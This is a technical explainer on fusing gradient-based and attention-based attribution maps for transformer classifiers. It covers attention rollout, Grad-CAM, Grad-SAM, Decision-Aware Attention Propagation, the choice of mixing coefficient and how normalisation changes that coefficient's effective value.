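# Combining gradient and attention explanations of neural classifiers, and choosing the mixing coefficient

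## Gradient signals, attention signals and the case for combining them

Attribution methods explain a single output of a neural network by scoring how much each part of the input mattered. These scores form an attribution map, which for images is usually displayed as a heatmap. For transformers, the type of network behind current language models and many image classifiers, two sources of attribution maps take little computation to obtain. The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each part of the input. Attention weights, which the network computes while producing the output, control how much information each part passes to the others. Several methods combine the two into one map, using a mixing coefficient to set how much each counts. Developers usually choose this coefficient by hand, and it is hard to show that one choice is better than another.

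Whether merging is a good idea at all depends on what each source gets wrong when used alone.

### From a sentence to a class score

A transformer that classifies restaurant reviews as positive or negative first splits a review, such as "good service, horrible food", into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a token. Many of these classifiers also add a classification token, usually written CLS, which doesn't represent any word or patch. The network predicts the class from that token's final embedding.

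In between, the embeddings pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head computes a weight for every pair of tokens. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, give the standard formula:

attention output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) × V

Q, K and V hold learned projections of the embeddings (queries, keys and values), and d is the length of a key. The softmax makes the weights for each receiving token positive and sum to one, so for each token a head outputs a weighted average of the values from all the tokens. A small feed-forward network then transforms each token separately. Residual connections add the input of each of these steps to its output, so a token keeps much of its earlier content.

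After the last layer, a classifier head turns the CLS embedding into one number per class, called the class score. We write f(x) for the score of the class under study. If that class is "negative", a sensible map of the review gives "horrible" a large positive number and "good" a negative one, because "good" lowers f(x).

### Gradient signals

The simplest gradient signal is the derivative of the class score with respect to each input value:

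plain gradient: ∂f/∂xᵢ

Many implementations take its absolute value. A common variant multiplies by the input itself:

gradient × input: xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

Both signals describe only the slope of f at the input, which can be nearly flat even when a feature has a large effect. Sarpong and Commey (2026) illustrate this in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* with the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). Moving x from 0 to 1 raises f by 0.993, but the gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034, so both signals are small and make x look nearly irrelevant. This problem is called saturation. In the review, "horrible" may already have pushed the negative score close to its ceiling, so a small change to the word would hardly move the score even if deleting it would reverse the prediction.

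Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, to the real input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

The scores add up exactly to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness, and in the example the method recovers the full 0.993. Software approximates the integral with some 20 to 300 steps, each of which needs its own pass through the network. Another drawback is that the map depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which a zero baseline and a mean baseline gave opposite signs for most features of the same input.

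In deep networks, the gradient can also change so quickly between nearby inputs that it resembles white noise, an effect known as shattering. Averaging the gradient over several noisy copies of the input helps, but makes the explanation somewhat less local.

Grad-CAM comes from convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image and produce a stack of feature maps, each a coarse grid recording where one visual pattern appears. Call the k-th feature map Aᵏ. Grad-CAM weights each one by its average gradient and keeps the positive part of the sum:

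wₖ = average over grid positions of ∂f/∂Aᵏ

Grad-CAM map = max(0, Σₖ wₖAᵏ)

A vision transformer has no single object that corresponds to Aᵏ, the feature map in Grad-CAM. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, list several candidates within one transformer layer, including the normalised embeddings, the attention matrices and the feed-forward output. They audited 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or closely related methods to vision transformers and found that most don't fully explain how they adapted the method. The choice of object matters for mixing because a "Grad-CAM signal" built on attention matrices already contains attention.

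A gradient is taken with respect to one class score, so in principle it yields a different map for each class. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, observed that in practice many gradient methods produce similar maps regardless of the class. They considered Grad-CAM class-specific but coarse. Even a clean input gradient combines every path from "horrible" to the class score into one number, so it can't show whether the word reached the CLS token directly or through "food".

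### Attention signals

The obvious attention signal is the CLS row of the last layer's attention matrix, averaged over heads. It contains the attention weights from the CLS token, which the classifier uses for its prediction, to each of the other tokens. Its weakness is that by the last layer, each token's embedding mixes information from several tokens. The embedding at the position of "food" may contain a good deal of information from "horrible", so a large weight on that position doesn't show which word the information came from.

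Attention rollout tries to undo the mixing. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average each layer's attention matrix W over heads, blend it equally with the identity matrix I to represent the residual connection, and multiply the results across layers:

A = 0.5W + 0.5I

rollout = A⁽ᴸ⁾ × … × A⁽²⁾ × A⁽¹⁾

The CLS row of the product is the attribution map. For example, suppose a model has two identical layers and two tokens, CLS and "horrible". In each layer, CLS gives weight 0.8 to "horrible" and 0.2 to itself, while "horrible" gives 0.6 to itself and 0.4 to CLS. After averaging with the identity matrix, CLS gives 0.4 to "horrible" and 0.6 to itself, and "horrible" gives 0.8 to itself. Information from "horrible" can reach the final CLS by two paths. It can move to CLS in the lower layer and stay there in the upper layer (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24), or stay at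 "horrible" in the lower layer and move to CLS in the upper layer (0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32). Rollout adds the two values, which gives "horrible" an attribution of 0.56.

Abnar and Zuidema tested this on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for instance, the verb should agree with "key", not "cabinets". They blanked out each word in turn, recorded the effect on the prediction, and correlated those effects with the attention scores. The average rank correlation was 0.29 for last-layer attention and 0.71 for rollout. For a larger pretrained sentiment model, they reported only correlations with input gradients, and rollout's advantage nearly vanished (0.13, against 0.09 for last-layer attention). The original support for rollout therefore comes mostly from one small model in 2020. They suggested adjusting attention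 weights with gradient-based methods as future work.

A more basic limitation of rollout is that its formula doesn't include a class score, so the map is identical for every class, as Chefer and colleagues pointed out. The same map of the review would have to explain both "negative" and "positive". All its entries are also non-negative, so it cannot mark "good" as evidence against the prediction.

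Attention rollout also omits most of the network. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, note that it leaves out the value and output projections, normalisation and the feed-forward layers. They also show that in deep networks, where rollout multiplies many matrices of averages, the rows of the product can approach one common profile if the averaging is strong enough. The CLS row then looks much like any other token's row, and the map describes where attention mass comes from in general more than what the classification token drew on. This contraction strengthened with depth in transformers they trained to predict age from metabolic measurements. Their mathematics doesn't guarantee that it must, and the models were small ones for tabular data, but they treat rollout as a diagnostic of how attention spreads and do not call it a faithful attribution.

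### The dispute over attention as explanation

Doubts about attention as an explanation go back to a 2019 argument over recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and typically had a single attention layer on top. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of importance, and changing it should change the prediction. They found that neither was reliably true. The rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged 0.37 on IMDb film reviews and around 0.1 on a newsgroup task. They computed those gradients with the attention weights held fixed, which might have caused some of the disagreement, but attention agreed about as poorly with a measure based on leaving out one word at a time. They could also construct very different attention weights that left the output unchanged. In one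 negative review, they moved the weight from "waste" to "was", and the model's score stayed at 0.01. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) cites another 2019 study, by Serrano and Smith, which altered attention weights and found that they often fail to identify the representations that matter most to the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation result but disputed the rest. They objected that a trained component computes the attention weights, so replacing them by hand, separately for each input, breaks the model being explained. They also argued that attention may be "an explanation; not the explanation", so the existence of an alternative does not refute it. Finally, they questioned the test cases. Freezing attention to uniform weights lowered F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) on one news task only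 from 0.964 to 0.960, and a task that does not need attention provides little evidence about it.

A further test imposed fixed attention weights on a simple network that processes each word without its neighbours. On IMDb, the weights from the trained model gave an F1 of 0.905, compared with 0.863 for uniform weights and 0.700 for weights trained to differ from the originals. This is decent evidence that learned attention carries information about words. On a medical task about anaemia, however, the altered weights did just as well as the originals.

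The debate over whether attention explains a model's predictions remains unresolved. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side. More recent defences of attention make modest claims. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) treats attention as partial transparency and checks it by removing the most-attended sentences. Eggen and colleagues grant that attention weights do not directly determine outputs, but argue that they can still inform other methods.

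Mixing requires only that attention contain useful information the gradient lacks, even if attention can't explain a prediction alone. The weak correlation between the two signals, which both sides accepted in 2019, is compatible with this, but equally compatible with attention being mostly noise. Correlation can't distinguish these possibilities, so researchers need a measure of how good a map is.

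### How researchers score a map

Faithfulness is how well an explanation map reflects what the model's output depends on, and plausibility is how well it matches what people consider the relevant evidence. The two can conflict. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map highlights the water, while a plausible one highlights the boat.

Deletion and insertion scores are meant to measure faithfulness. The deletion test removes parts of the full input, from the highest-ranked down, and plots the model's confidence in its chosen class. The score is the area under the curve, and lower is better. The insertion test adds parts in the same order to an empty or blurred input, and higher is better. Both scores depend on what replaces the missing parts. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested defect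 classifiers on maps of silicon wafers. When they replaced deleted pixels with zeros, rollout on a small vision transformer scored 0.211, and Grad-CAM on three other networks scored between 0.432 and 0.525. The ordering reversed when they used blur instead.

The faithfulness violation test checks signs. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, take the part x* with the largest score in absolute value, remove it, and measure the drop in confidence:

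ΔC = confidence with x* − confidence without x*

A violation occurs when the score and ΔC have opposite signs. For example, if the model predicts "negative" and raw attention puts its largest weight on "good", removing "good" should raise the model's confidence. ΔC is then negative while the attention weight is positive, which is a violation.

Measures of plausibility need human annotation. The pointing game, a common localisation score for images, counts a hit when the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box around the object. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) ran it on 1,000 images and found that even a random point hits the box about 61% of the time. For text, token-F1 compares the words a map selects with a human rationale, the words an annotator marked as the evidence. If the annotator marks "horrible" and "food" and the map selects "horrible"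 and "good", precision, recall and F1 are all one half. An unfaithful map can score high on either measure, and the measures often rank different maps best.

### The mixing formula and the claim behind it

The basic formula is a convex combination, a weighted sum whose weights are non-negative and add up to one:

fused map = λ × gradient signal + (1 − λ) × attention signal, with 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1

At λ = 1 only the gradient signal remains, and at λ = 0 only attention. Other methods multiply the signals instead of adding them. With invented numbers for the review and λ = 0.5, the sum works out as follows:

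| Token | Gradient signal | Attention signal | Fused map |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | −0.40 | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| service | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| horrible | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| food | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The formula rests on the claim that the two signals err in different ways, so each can make up for some of the other's mistakes. Cui, Fan and Chen (2026) argue in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* that the gradient passes through the later non-linear steps and the classifier head, all of which rollout leaves out. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a systematic review, also recommends supplementing attention with gradient-based or perturbation-based methods for more precise explanations.

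Mixing two signals that make different errors doesn't guarantee a more accurate map. Suppose that a true map existed and that each signal equalled it plus random error averaging zero. If the errors are equally large, λ = 0.5 halves the error variance when they are uncorrelated, but mixing gains nothing when they are perfectly correlated. If attention's typical error is twice the gradient's and the correlation between them is 0.5, the best λ is 1, which leaves attention out. The right coefficient therefore depends on the size and correlation of the errors, which can't be measured for real networks because nobody has a true map to compare against.

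There is evidence that gradient and attention signals behave differently. Nishankar and colleagues compared 13 attribution methods on eight image classifiers, and could run both Grad-CAM and rollout on the one standard vision transformer among them. They also measured each map's sensitivity to small changes in the input, where a lower score means a more stable map. Grad-CAM hit the box 93% of the time but had a sensitivity of 1.939. Rollout was far more stable, with a sensitivity of 0.090, but hit the box only 64% of the time.

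This is the cleanest recent contrast between the two kinds of signal, but it only partly supports the claim. Rollout's hit rate of 64% is barely above the 61% for a random point, which suggests that it adds little to Grad-CAM on this measure. Its stability may be a virtue, but a map that ignored the image would also be perfectly stable. The benchmark also didn't test a mixture of rollout and Grad-CAM.

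The 2022 experiments by Liu and colleagues give stronger evidence that gradients repair a fault in attention. Raw attention failed their sign test in 28% to 40% of cases on three datasets, and attention multiplied by its gradient failed in 2% to 6%. However, a weighted sum does not always keep the gradient's sign as the product does. In the review, "good" keeps its negative score only while λ stays above 3/7, or about 0.43. At λ = 0.4 its fused score is +0.02, so the map shows "good" as a reason for the negative verdict. Their test would miss this change because it examines only the top-scoring token, which is "horrible" at every value of λ.

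## Products, weighted sums and weighted propagation

A method can add gradient and attention signals in a weighted sum, multiply them, or use one to adjust the attention matrices before rollout multiplies those matrices across layers. This choice comes before the choice of mixing coefficient, and it can matter more.

### How a product and a sum rank the same tokens

Take the three-word review "horrible food service", with invented scores for the class "negative":

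| Token | Gradient signal | Attention signal | Product | Sum at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| horrible | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| food | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| service | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.35 |

The product ranks "food" first and the sum ranks it last, because a product favours tokens on which the signals agree, while a sum lets a strong signal make up for a weak one. No value of λ makes the sum rank "food" first. "Food" scores 0.30 at every λ, but "horrible" scores higher whenever λ is above 0.29, and "service" scores higher whenever λ is below 0.6.

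The difference is larger when one signal is zero. If the attention of 0.10 on "horrible" moved to "food", the product for "horrible" would be zero and the word would drop to last place. The sum would still put it first, with 0.40. Which result is better depends on why the signal is zero. A gradient near zero may only reflect saturation, in which case the product gives a score near zero to a word that decided the prediction. But the sum keeps the noise in both signals. "Service" comes second in the table almost entirely because of its attention weight, whether or not the model used the word.

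A product also keeps the negative score of "good" in the earlier review "good service, horrible food", while a sum loses it when λ is low.

Many methods clip negative values to zero. Clipping the product gives "good" a score of 0, so the map no longer separates evidence against the class from words that had no influence. With a sum at λ = 0.5, the result depends on when the clipping happens. Clipping the finished map also gives 0. Clipping the gradient signal before adding leaves half of the word's attention signal, 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15. This is the score that "food" had in that review's fused map, so "good" looks like modest support for the class even though it counts against it.

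### Attention times its gradient

Most product methods don't multiply two finished maps. They multiply each attention weight by its own attention gradient, the derivative of the class score with respect to that weight:

Aᵢⱼ × ∂f/∂Aᵢⱼ

Here Aᵢⱼ is the weight that token i gives to token j. The product is a linear estimate of how much that weight contributes to the class score. Cui and Fan (2026), in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, illustrate this with a toy transformer that has three attention layers, residual connections and no non-linear steps. When they included the residual connections, the products in each layer added up to 0.0955, exactly the model's output. In a real transformer the estimate is approximate, and it has the same problem with saturation as the gradient.

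Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021), in *Grad-SAM*, turned the product into a score for each token of a text:

score of token j = average over layers, heads and tokens i of Aᵢⱼ × max(0, ∂f/∂Aᵢⱼ)

They tested each ingredient separately on BERT, a text transformer. In each text they kept the highest-ranked 20% of tokens (30% for IMDb film reviews) and masked the rest, then measured how well the model still classified the texts. The scores below are F1 averaged over classes. With the full text, the model scored 0.942 on AG News, a news-topic task, and 0.957 on IMDb.

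| Version | AG News | IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| Attention alone | 0.855 | 0.837 |
| Attention gradient alone | 0.792 | 0.715 |
| Clipped attention gradient alone | 0.911 | 0.946 |
| Attention × attention gradient | 0.778 | 0.743 |
| Attention × clipped attention gradient (Grad-SAM) | 0.921 | 0.949 |

Most of the benefit came from clipping the gradient. Multiplying the clipped gradient by attention added only 0.010 and 0.003. Without clipping, the product did worse than attention alone. Barkan and colleagues explain that many attention weights are close to zero but have negative gradients, and that these small negative terms together cancel the few large positive ones.

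A second test masked the top 20% of tokens and measured the drop in accuracy. Attention helped slightly more in this test. On a sentence-level sentiment task, accuracy fell by 19.5 points with Grad-SAM and 17.9 with the clipped gradient. On AG News, however, it fell by only 14.0 points with Grad-SAM, compared with 17.7 with the CLS token's attention weights. The ablation gives strong evidence for using the clipped gradient, but only weak evidence that multiplying it by attention improves the explanation.

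Because attention is never negative, clipping the gradient before multiplying it by attention gives the same result as clipping the product. However, it does matter whether clipping comes before or after averaging over heads. If two heads have products of +0.3 and −0.2 for the same pair of tokens, clipping first gives an average of 0.15, and averaging first gives 0.05. The order makes no difference when there is only one head, as in *Debunking Grad-ECLIP* (2026), which uses the single-head product to rebuild an explanation method for CLIP, a model that matches images to text.

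A recent extension corrects a subtler error. Attention weights in a head sum to one, so blocking one token sends its share to the others. Suppose a head gives three tokens weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with attention gradients of 2, 1 and 1. The ordinary product for the middle token is +0.3, which suggests that the token supports the output. But if we block it and rescale the other weights to sum to one, the head's contribution rises from 1.5 to (0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 1) / 0.7 = 1.71. The token was holding the score down, because it took attention away from a more useful one. Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, account for this by subtracting the head's attention-weighted average gradient Ḡ from the token's gradient Gⱼ:

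fall in score from blocking token j ≈ Aⱼ(Gⱼ − Ḡ) / (1 − Aⱼ)

In the example, this gives 0.3 × (1 − 1.5) / 0.7 = −0.21, the correct answer. Wahba and colleagues compared the estimates with the actual effects of blocking attention on six vision-language models, and the median rank correlation was at least 0.999 on every model. These models generate text, so the evidence for classifiers is indirect. WISH uses the estimate only to select heads, then builds its heatmap from attention gradients.

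The same experiments compare attention directly with attention times gradient. On the PASCAL VOC image set, the product did better on the deletion test for all six models. Its overlap with outlines of the named objects was higher than attention's on three models and lower on the other three. The overlap rose from 11.2% to 20.0% on LLaVA-1.5 but fell from 14.2% to 8.6% on Qwen3-VL. Multiplying by the gradient therefore seems to improve faithfulness more reliably than localisation.

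### Weights inside the propagation

A method can also insert weights at any point before rollout multiplies the layers together.

Some methods replace rollout's plain average over heads with a weighted average. If two heads give "horrible" attention of 0.9 and 0.1, the plain average is 0.5, but head weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.74. GMAR derives such weights from gradients. *DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) also weights heads, but it then sums gradient maps instead of multiplying attention matrices. For each word that a vision-language model generates, it takes a head's largest gradient on any image token, subtracts the head's largest gradient on any text token, and sets negative results to zero. A head with values of 0.6 and 0.2 gets a weight of 0.4, and one with 0.3 and 0.5 gets a weight of zero.

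Each layer's weight sets how much its attention counts relative to its residual connection. If a layer's attention weight is zero, its matrix becomes the identity and leaves the product unchanged.

Weighted propagation applies the token weights once in every layer. In the two-layer rollout example of the previous section, "horrible" received 0.56 and CLS kept 0.44. If we halve the weight of "horrible" in the finished map and rescale the scores to sum to one, it gets 0.39. If we instead halve it inside both layers, rescaling each row every time, it gets 0.35. The difference is small here but can grow with more layers.

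The most influential method of this type comes from Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*. For a model with self-attention only, it has two steps:

Ā = average over heads of max(0, A × ∂f/∂A)

R ← R + ĀR

R starts as the identity matrix, and the second step runs once per layer. This multiplies the matrices I + Ā across layers, so it is rollout with gradient-weighted attention. Unlike plain rollout, it gives a different map for each class.

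Chefer and colleagues ran a deletion test on a base-size vision transformer that measured accuracy instead of confidence. Their method scored 17.3, compared with 20.1 for rollout and 34.1 for Grad-CAM (lower is better). Their 2020 method, which used a more complicated relevance score in place of raw attention, scored 17.0, only slightly better than the simpler product.

*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) measured how well existing explanation methods for text classifiers matched the words that people had marked as important. The 2021 method and a variant of it tied for the best F1 on film-review sentiment, at 0.350. On hate speech, the 2021 method scored 0.391, just behind Grad-CAM at 0.396.

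It is less clear that the propagation does any work. For two layers, the product expands to:

(I + Ā₂)(I + Ā₁) = I + Ā₁ + Ā₂ + Ā₂Ā₁

Only the last term combines information across layers. Cui and Fan measured the entries of Ā on 5,000 images with a base-size vision transformer and found an average of about 0.00002, so products of two or more of these matrices are close to zero. When they dropped these products and summed only the Ā matrices, the patch-removal results were nearly identical. On this model, the method amounts to summing attention times gradient over the layers, much like Grad-SAM restricted to the CLS row.

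The size of the cross-layer terms also depends on the scale of the output. In the toy transformer, these terms were 2% to 3% of the plain sum for the two patches. After Cui and Fan multiplied the inputs by 10,000, the terms were more than 10,000 times larger than the plain sum. Cui and Fan also object that multiplying contributions has no clear meaning. If a model predicts a length in metres, each entry of Ā is in metres, but each entry of Ā₂Ā₁ is in square metres.

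These findings may not carry over to models that process images and text in separate streams. In such models, Chefer and colleagues noticed that gradients tend to shrink the values, and they rescale the accumulated rows before combining the streams. Cui and Fan do suggest re-examining other methods that weight attention before rollout, including, by their classification, MATEX, a method for medical images.

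In propagation, clipping also prevents two negative entries in successive layers from multiplying to a positive one. Cui and colleagues tried keeping the signs. On images with two objects, such as a zebra and an elephant, the signed version marked one animal as positive and the other as negative, with less background noise than the clipped version. On images with a single object, it failed to cover the object properly, and they had to introduce a second class to get a usable map. Taking absolute values highlighted objects but could not distinguish between classes. Their evidence is a set of example heatmaps, which show that signs can be informative but not how often.

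### Decision-Aware Attention Propagation

Jo, Jang and Park (2026), in *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability*, put a Grad-CAM map directly into rollout. Their method, abbreviated DAP, first rescales the Grad-CAM scores s so that the lowest-scoring patch gets 0 and the highest gets 1:

dⱼ = (sⱼ − min s) / (max s − min s)

The CLS token gets a fixed value of 1. This list of values, called the decision prior, is the same in every layer. DAP then averages the attention heads, adds the identity matrix to get Ã, multiplies each entry by the priors of both tokens, and divides each row by its total:

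Tᵢⱼ = Ãᵢⱼdᵢdⱼ / Σₖ Ãᵢₖdᵢdₖ

The final map is the CLS row of the product of the T matrices.

Jo and colleagues describe the pairwise weight dᵢdⱼ as a way of favouring connections between two tokens that both matter to the prediction. The normalisation undoes half of it. Since dᵢ is the same throughout row i, it comes out of the sum in the denominator and cancels whenever it isn't zero:

Tᵢⱼ = dᵢÃᵢⱼdⱼ / (dᵢ Σₖ Ãᵢₖdₖ) = Ãᵢⱼdⱼ / Σₖ Ãᵢₖdₖ

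Only the prior of the attended token j has any effect. Suppose the CLS row of Ã is (1.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4) for CLS and three patches, and the priors are (1, 1, 0.5, 0). Multiplying gives (1.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0), and dividing by the total of 1.5 gives (0.80, 0.13, 0.07, 0). The last patch had twice the attention of either other patch but ends up with a weight of zero. Jo and colleagues note the cancellation, after finding that a version with only dⱼ produced identical results.

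If dᵢ is zero, the whole row becomes 0/0, which is undefined. This is common because the rescaling always gives the lowest-scoring patch a prior of exactly zero. The undefined row should not change the final map, since every defined row gives that patch a weight of zero and nothing flows through it. Software still needs to handle the row explicitly, for example by using the simplified formula, because zero times an undefined number is undefined. The zero prior also gives the patch itself a final score of zero, however much attention it received. Like the product, DAP therefore erases anything that one signal scores at zero.

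Jo and colleagues tested DAP on four sizes of vision transformer, from tiny (ViT-T) to large (ViT-L), using 800 ImageNet images spread evenly over 200 classes. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better.

| Model | Insertion: rollout | Insertion: Grad-CAM | Insertion: DAP | Deletion: rollout | Deletion: Grad-CAM | Deletion: DAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 0.533 | 0.494 | 0.510 | 0.187 | 0.211 | 0.200 |
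| ViT-S | 0.583 | 0.689 | 0.696 | 0.327 | 0.205 | 0.209 |
| ViT-B | 0.654 | 0.748 | 0.755 | 0.397 | 0.248 | 0.249 |
| ViT-L | 0.694 | 0.795 | 0.798 | 0.564 | 0.383 | 0.398 |

DAP clearly beats rollout on the three larger models, but so does Grad-CAM. On those models, adding attention to Grad-CAM raised insertion by no more than 0.007 and made deletion slightly worse. Other methods that use attention gradients also performed about as well as DAP. On ViT-L, LeGrad scored 0.805 on insertion and 0.343 on deletion, better than DAP on both.

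The evidence for DAP is stronger on a test of whether the top 10% of patches are enough to preserve the prediction. On ViT-B, the patches chosen by DAP retained 63% of the model's original confidence, compared with 57% for Grad-CAM's and 27% for rollout's. DAP's lead over Grad-CAM was smaller on ViT-L (73% against 72%).

An ablation suggests that most of this benefit doesn't require changing the propagation. Jo and colleagues compared DAP with a version that runs ordinary rollout and applies the prior only at the end. On ViT-B, both retained 63% of the confidence. They also measured class sensitivity, using the rank correlation between the maps for the predicted class and the runner-up. This version scored 0.252, close to DAP's 0.259. Plain rollout scored 0.000 because it produces the same map for both classes.

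DAP's clear advantage over the simpler version was the agreement between its intermediate-layer maps and its final map (0.865 against −0.134). Jo and colleagues take this as the main reason to put the prior inside the propagation. But a method's maps can agree at every layer and still be wrong about the model, and DAP scored only 0.103 on this measure for the same model in their main comparison. On the evidence so far, multiplying two finished maps does nearly as well.

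The results also depend on which version of Grad-CAM supplies the prior. Wall and colleagues describe versions for vision transformers that weight features by the average gradient over all tokens or by the gradient at the CLS token alone, and show that this choice can change the heatmap substantially. Grad-CAM did much worse than rollout in the 2021 tests by Chefer and colleagues, who applied it to the last layer's attention heads, but much better in most of the tests by Jo and colleagues. Different versions of Grad-CAM may help explain this, but the two groups also used different removal tests, so the comparison is only suggestive.

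### Doing without a coefficient

DAP, Grad-SAM and the 2021 method by Chefer and colleagues have no mixing coefficient to set, so they are easier to reproduce, and nobody can improve their published scores by trying many values and reporting the best. A simple product also keeps the same ranking when either signal is multiplied by a positive constant, whereas rescaling one signal in a weighted sum can change the ranking.

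The drawback is that users can't reduce the influence of a signal that works badly on their model. For example, DAP does poorly on ViT-T, and it has no setting to turn down the prior, which is a more likely cause than the one Jo and colleagues suggest. They suggest that small models have weaker representations and less reliable attention, but rollout, which uses only attention, was the best of the three methods on ViT-T, and Grad-CAM was the worst.

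A simple way to add a mixing coefficient to DAP is to raise dⱼ to a power β. Setting β = 0 gives plain rollout (counting 0⁰ as 1), β = 1 gives DAP, and values in between give intermediate mixtures. DAP can therefore be seen as fixing β at 1 for every model and image. On ViT-T, β = 0 would have raised the insertion score from 0.510 to 0.533.

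## How normalisation changes what a coefficient means

A weighted sum lets users give less weight to a signal that works badly, but λ means little until both signals are on a stated scale. Attention weights lie between 0 and 1, while gradient scores have no fixed range and vary in size with the model, the input and which output the software differentiates. If the gradient scores are typically a hundredth of the attention scores, a map with λ = 0.5 is almost entirely attention. Normalisation rescales the signals before the method adds them, so the choice of normalisation changes the effect of a given λ.

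### The effective coefficient

Suppose we multiply every gradient score a by a positive constant s and leave the attention scores b alone. The fused score becomes:

λsa + (1 − λ)b

Dividing every token's score by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking. If we divide by λs + 1 − λ, we get a convex combination of the original signals with a new coefficient:

effective λ = λs / (λs + 1 − λ)

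With λ = 0.5 and s = 10, the effective λ is 5 / 5.5 = 0.91. Adding a constant to every score in one signal doesn't change the ranking either. Min-max scaling, which DAP uses to rescale its Grad-CAM scores to between 0 and 1, subtracts a constant from a signal and divides the result by the signal's range, so it affects the ranking for a single input in the same way as changing λ.

This example uses three tokens with gradient scores (0.08, 0.02, 0.01), attention scores (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and λ = 0.5. The last column gives the coefficient that would produce the same ranking from the original scores.

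| Normalisation | Gradient signal | Attention signal | Fused map | Ranking of tokens | Effective λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.20, 0.50, 0.30 | 0.140, 0.260, 0.155 | 2, 3, 1 | 0.50 |
| Min-max | 1.00, 0.14, 0.00 | 0.00, 1.00, 0.33 | 0.50, 0.57, 0.17 | 2, 1, 3 | 0.81 |
| Divide by maximum | 1.00, 0.25, 0.13 | 0.40, 1.00, 0.60 | 0.70, 0.63, 0.36 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.86 |
| Divide by sum | 0.73, 0.18, 0.09 | 0.20, 0.50, 0.30 | 0.46, 0.34, 0.20 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.90 |
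| Ranks (3 = highest) | 3, 2, 1 | 1, 3, 2 | 2.0, 2.5, 1.5 | 2, 1, 3 | none |

Token 1 moves from last place to first although λ never changes. Min-max scaling, for example, divides the gradient signal by its range of 0.07 and the attention signal by its range of 0.3. This is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by 0.3 / 0.07 = 4.3, which gives an effective λ of 0.81. Rank normalisation has no effective λ in general because it doesn't multiply all the scores by one constant.

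We can find where two tokens i and j swap places by setting their fused scores equal:

λaᵢ + (1 − λ)bᵢ = λaⱼ + (1 − λ)bⱼ

Solving for λ gives the swap point:

λ* = (bⱼ − bᵢ) / ((aᵢ − aⱼ) + (bⱼ − bᵢ))

The coefficient at which two tokens swap ranks lies strictly between 0 and 1 only if the two signals order those tokens differently. With the original scores, token 1 overtakes token 3 at 0.1 / (0.07 + 0.1) = 0.59 and token 2 at 0.3 / (0.06 + 0.3) = 0.83. Tokens 2 and 3 never swap, because token 2 has the higher score in both signals. The ranking is 2, 3, 1 below 0.59, then 2, 1, 3 up to 0.83, and 1, 2, 3 above that, which matches the first four rows of the table.

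### Outliers, signs and differences between inputs

The common schemes differ in three ways that matter for mixing:

| Scheme | Effect of one extreme score | Signed scores | Effective λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | Squeezes all the others together | Moves zero | Varies with each input's range |
| Maximum (absolute) | Squeezes all the others together | Keeps signs | Varies with each input's peak |
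| Sum of absolute values (L1) | Milder when there are many tokens | Keeps signs | Varies with each input's total |
| Rank | Almost none | Keeps the order, loses zero | No single value |

Suppose an image has 196 patches with gradient scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and noise raises one score to 100. Min-max and maximum scaling both shrink the other 195 scores to about a hundredth of what they would be without the noise. At λ = 0.5, those patches are then ranked as they would have been at λ = 0.01 without the noise. Dividing by the sum only halves their scores, as if λ were 0.33. Rank normalisation moves the noisy patch to the top and leaves the other scores almost unchanged.

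Even without an outlier, the maximum is an unstable divisor. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that the maximum of a random sample tends to grow with sample size. For normally distributed noise, the highest of 196 patch scores is typically about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, while the highest of 50,176 pixel scores is about 4.2 above it. The paper instead divides by the root mean square of the scores, also called second-moment scaling. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, describes min-max scaling as widely used and second-moment scaling as more robust to outliers. In the 196-patch example, however, second-moment scaling would still shrink the other scores to about a twelfth.

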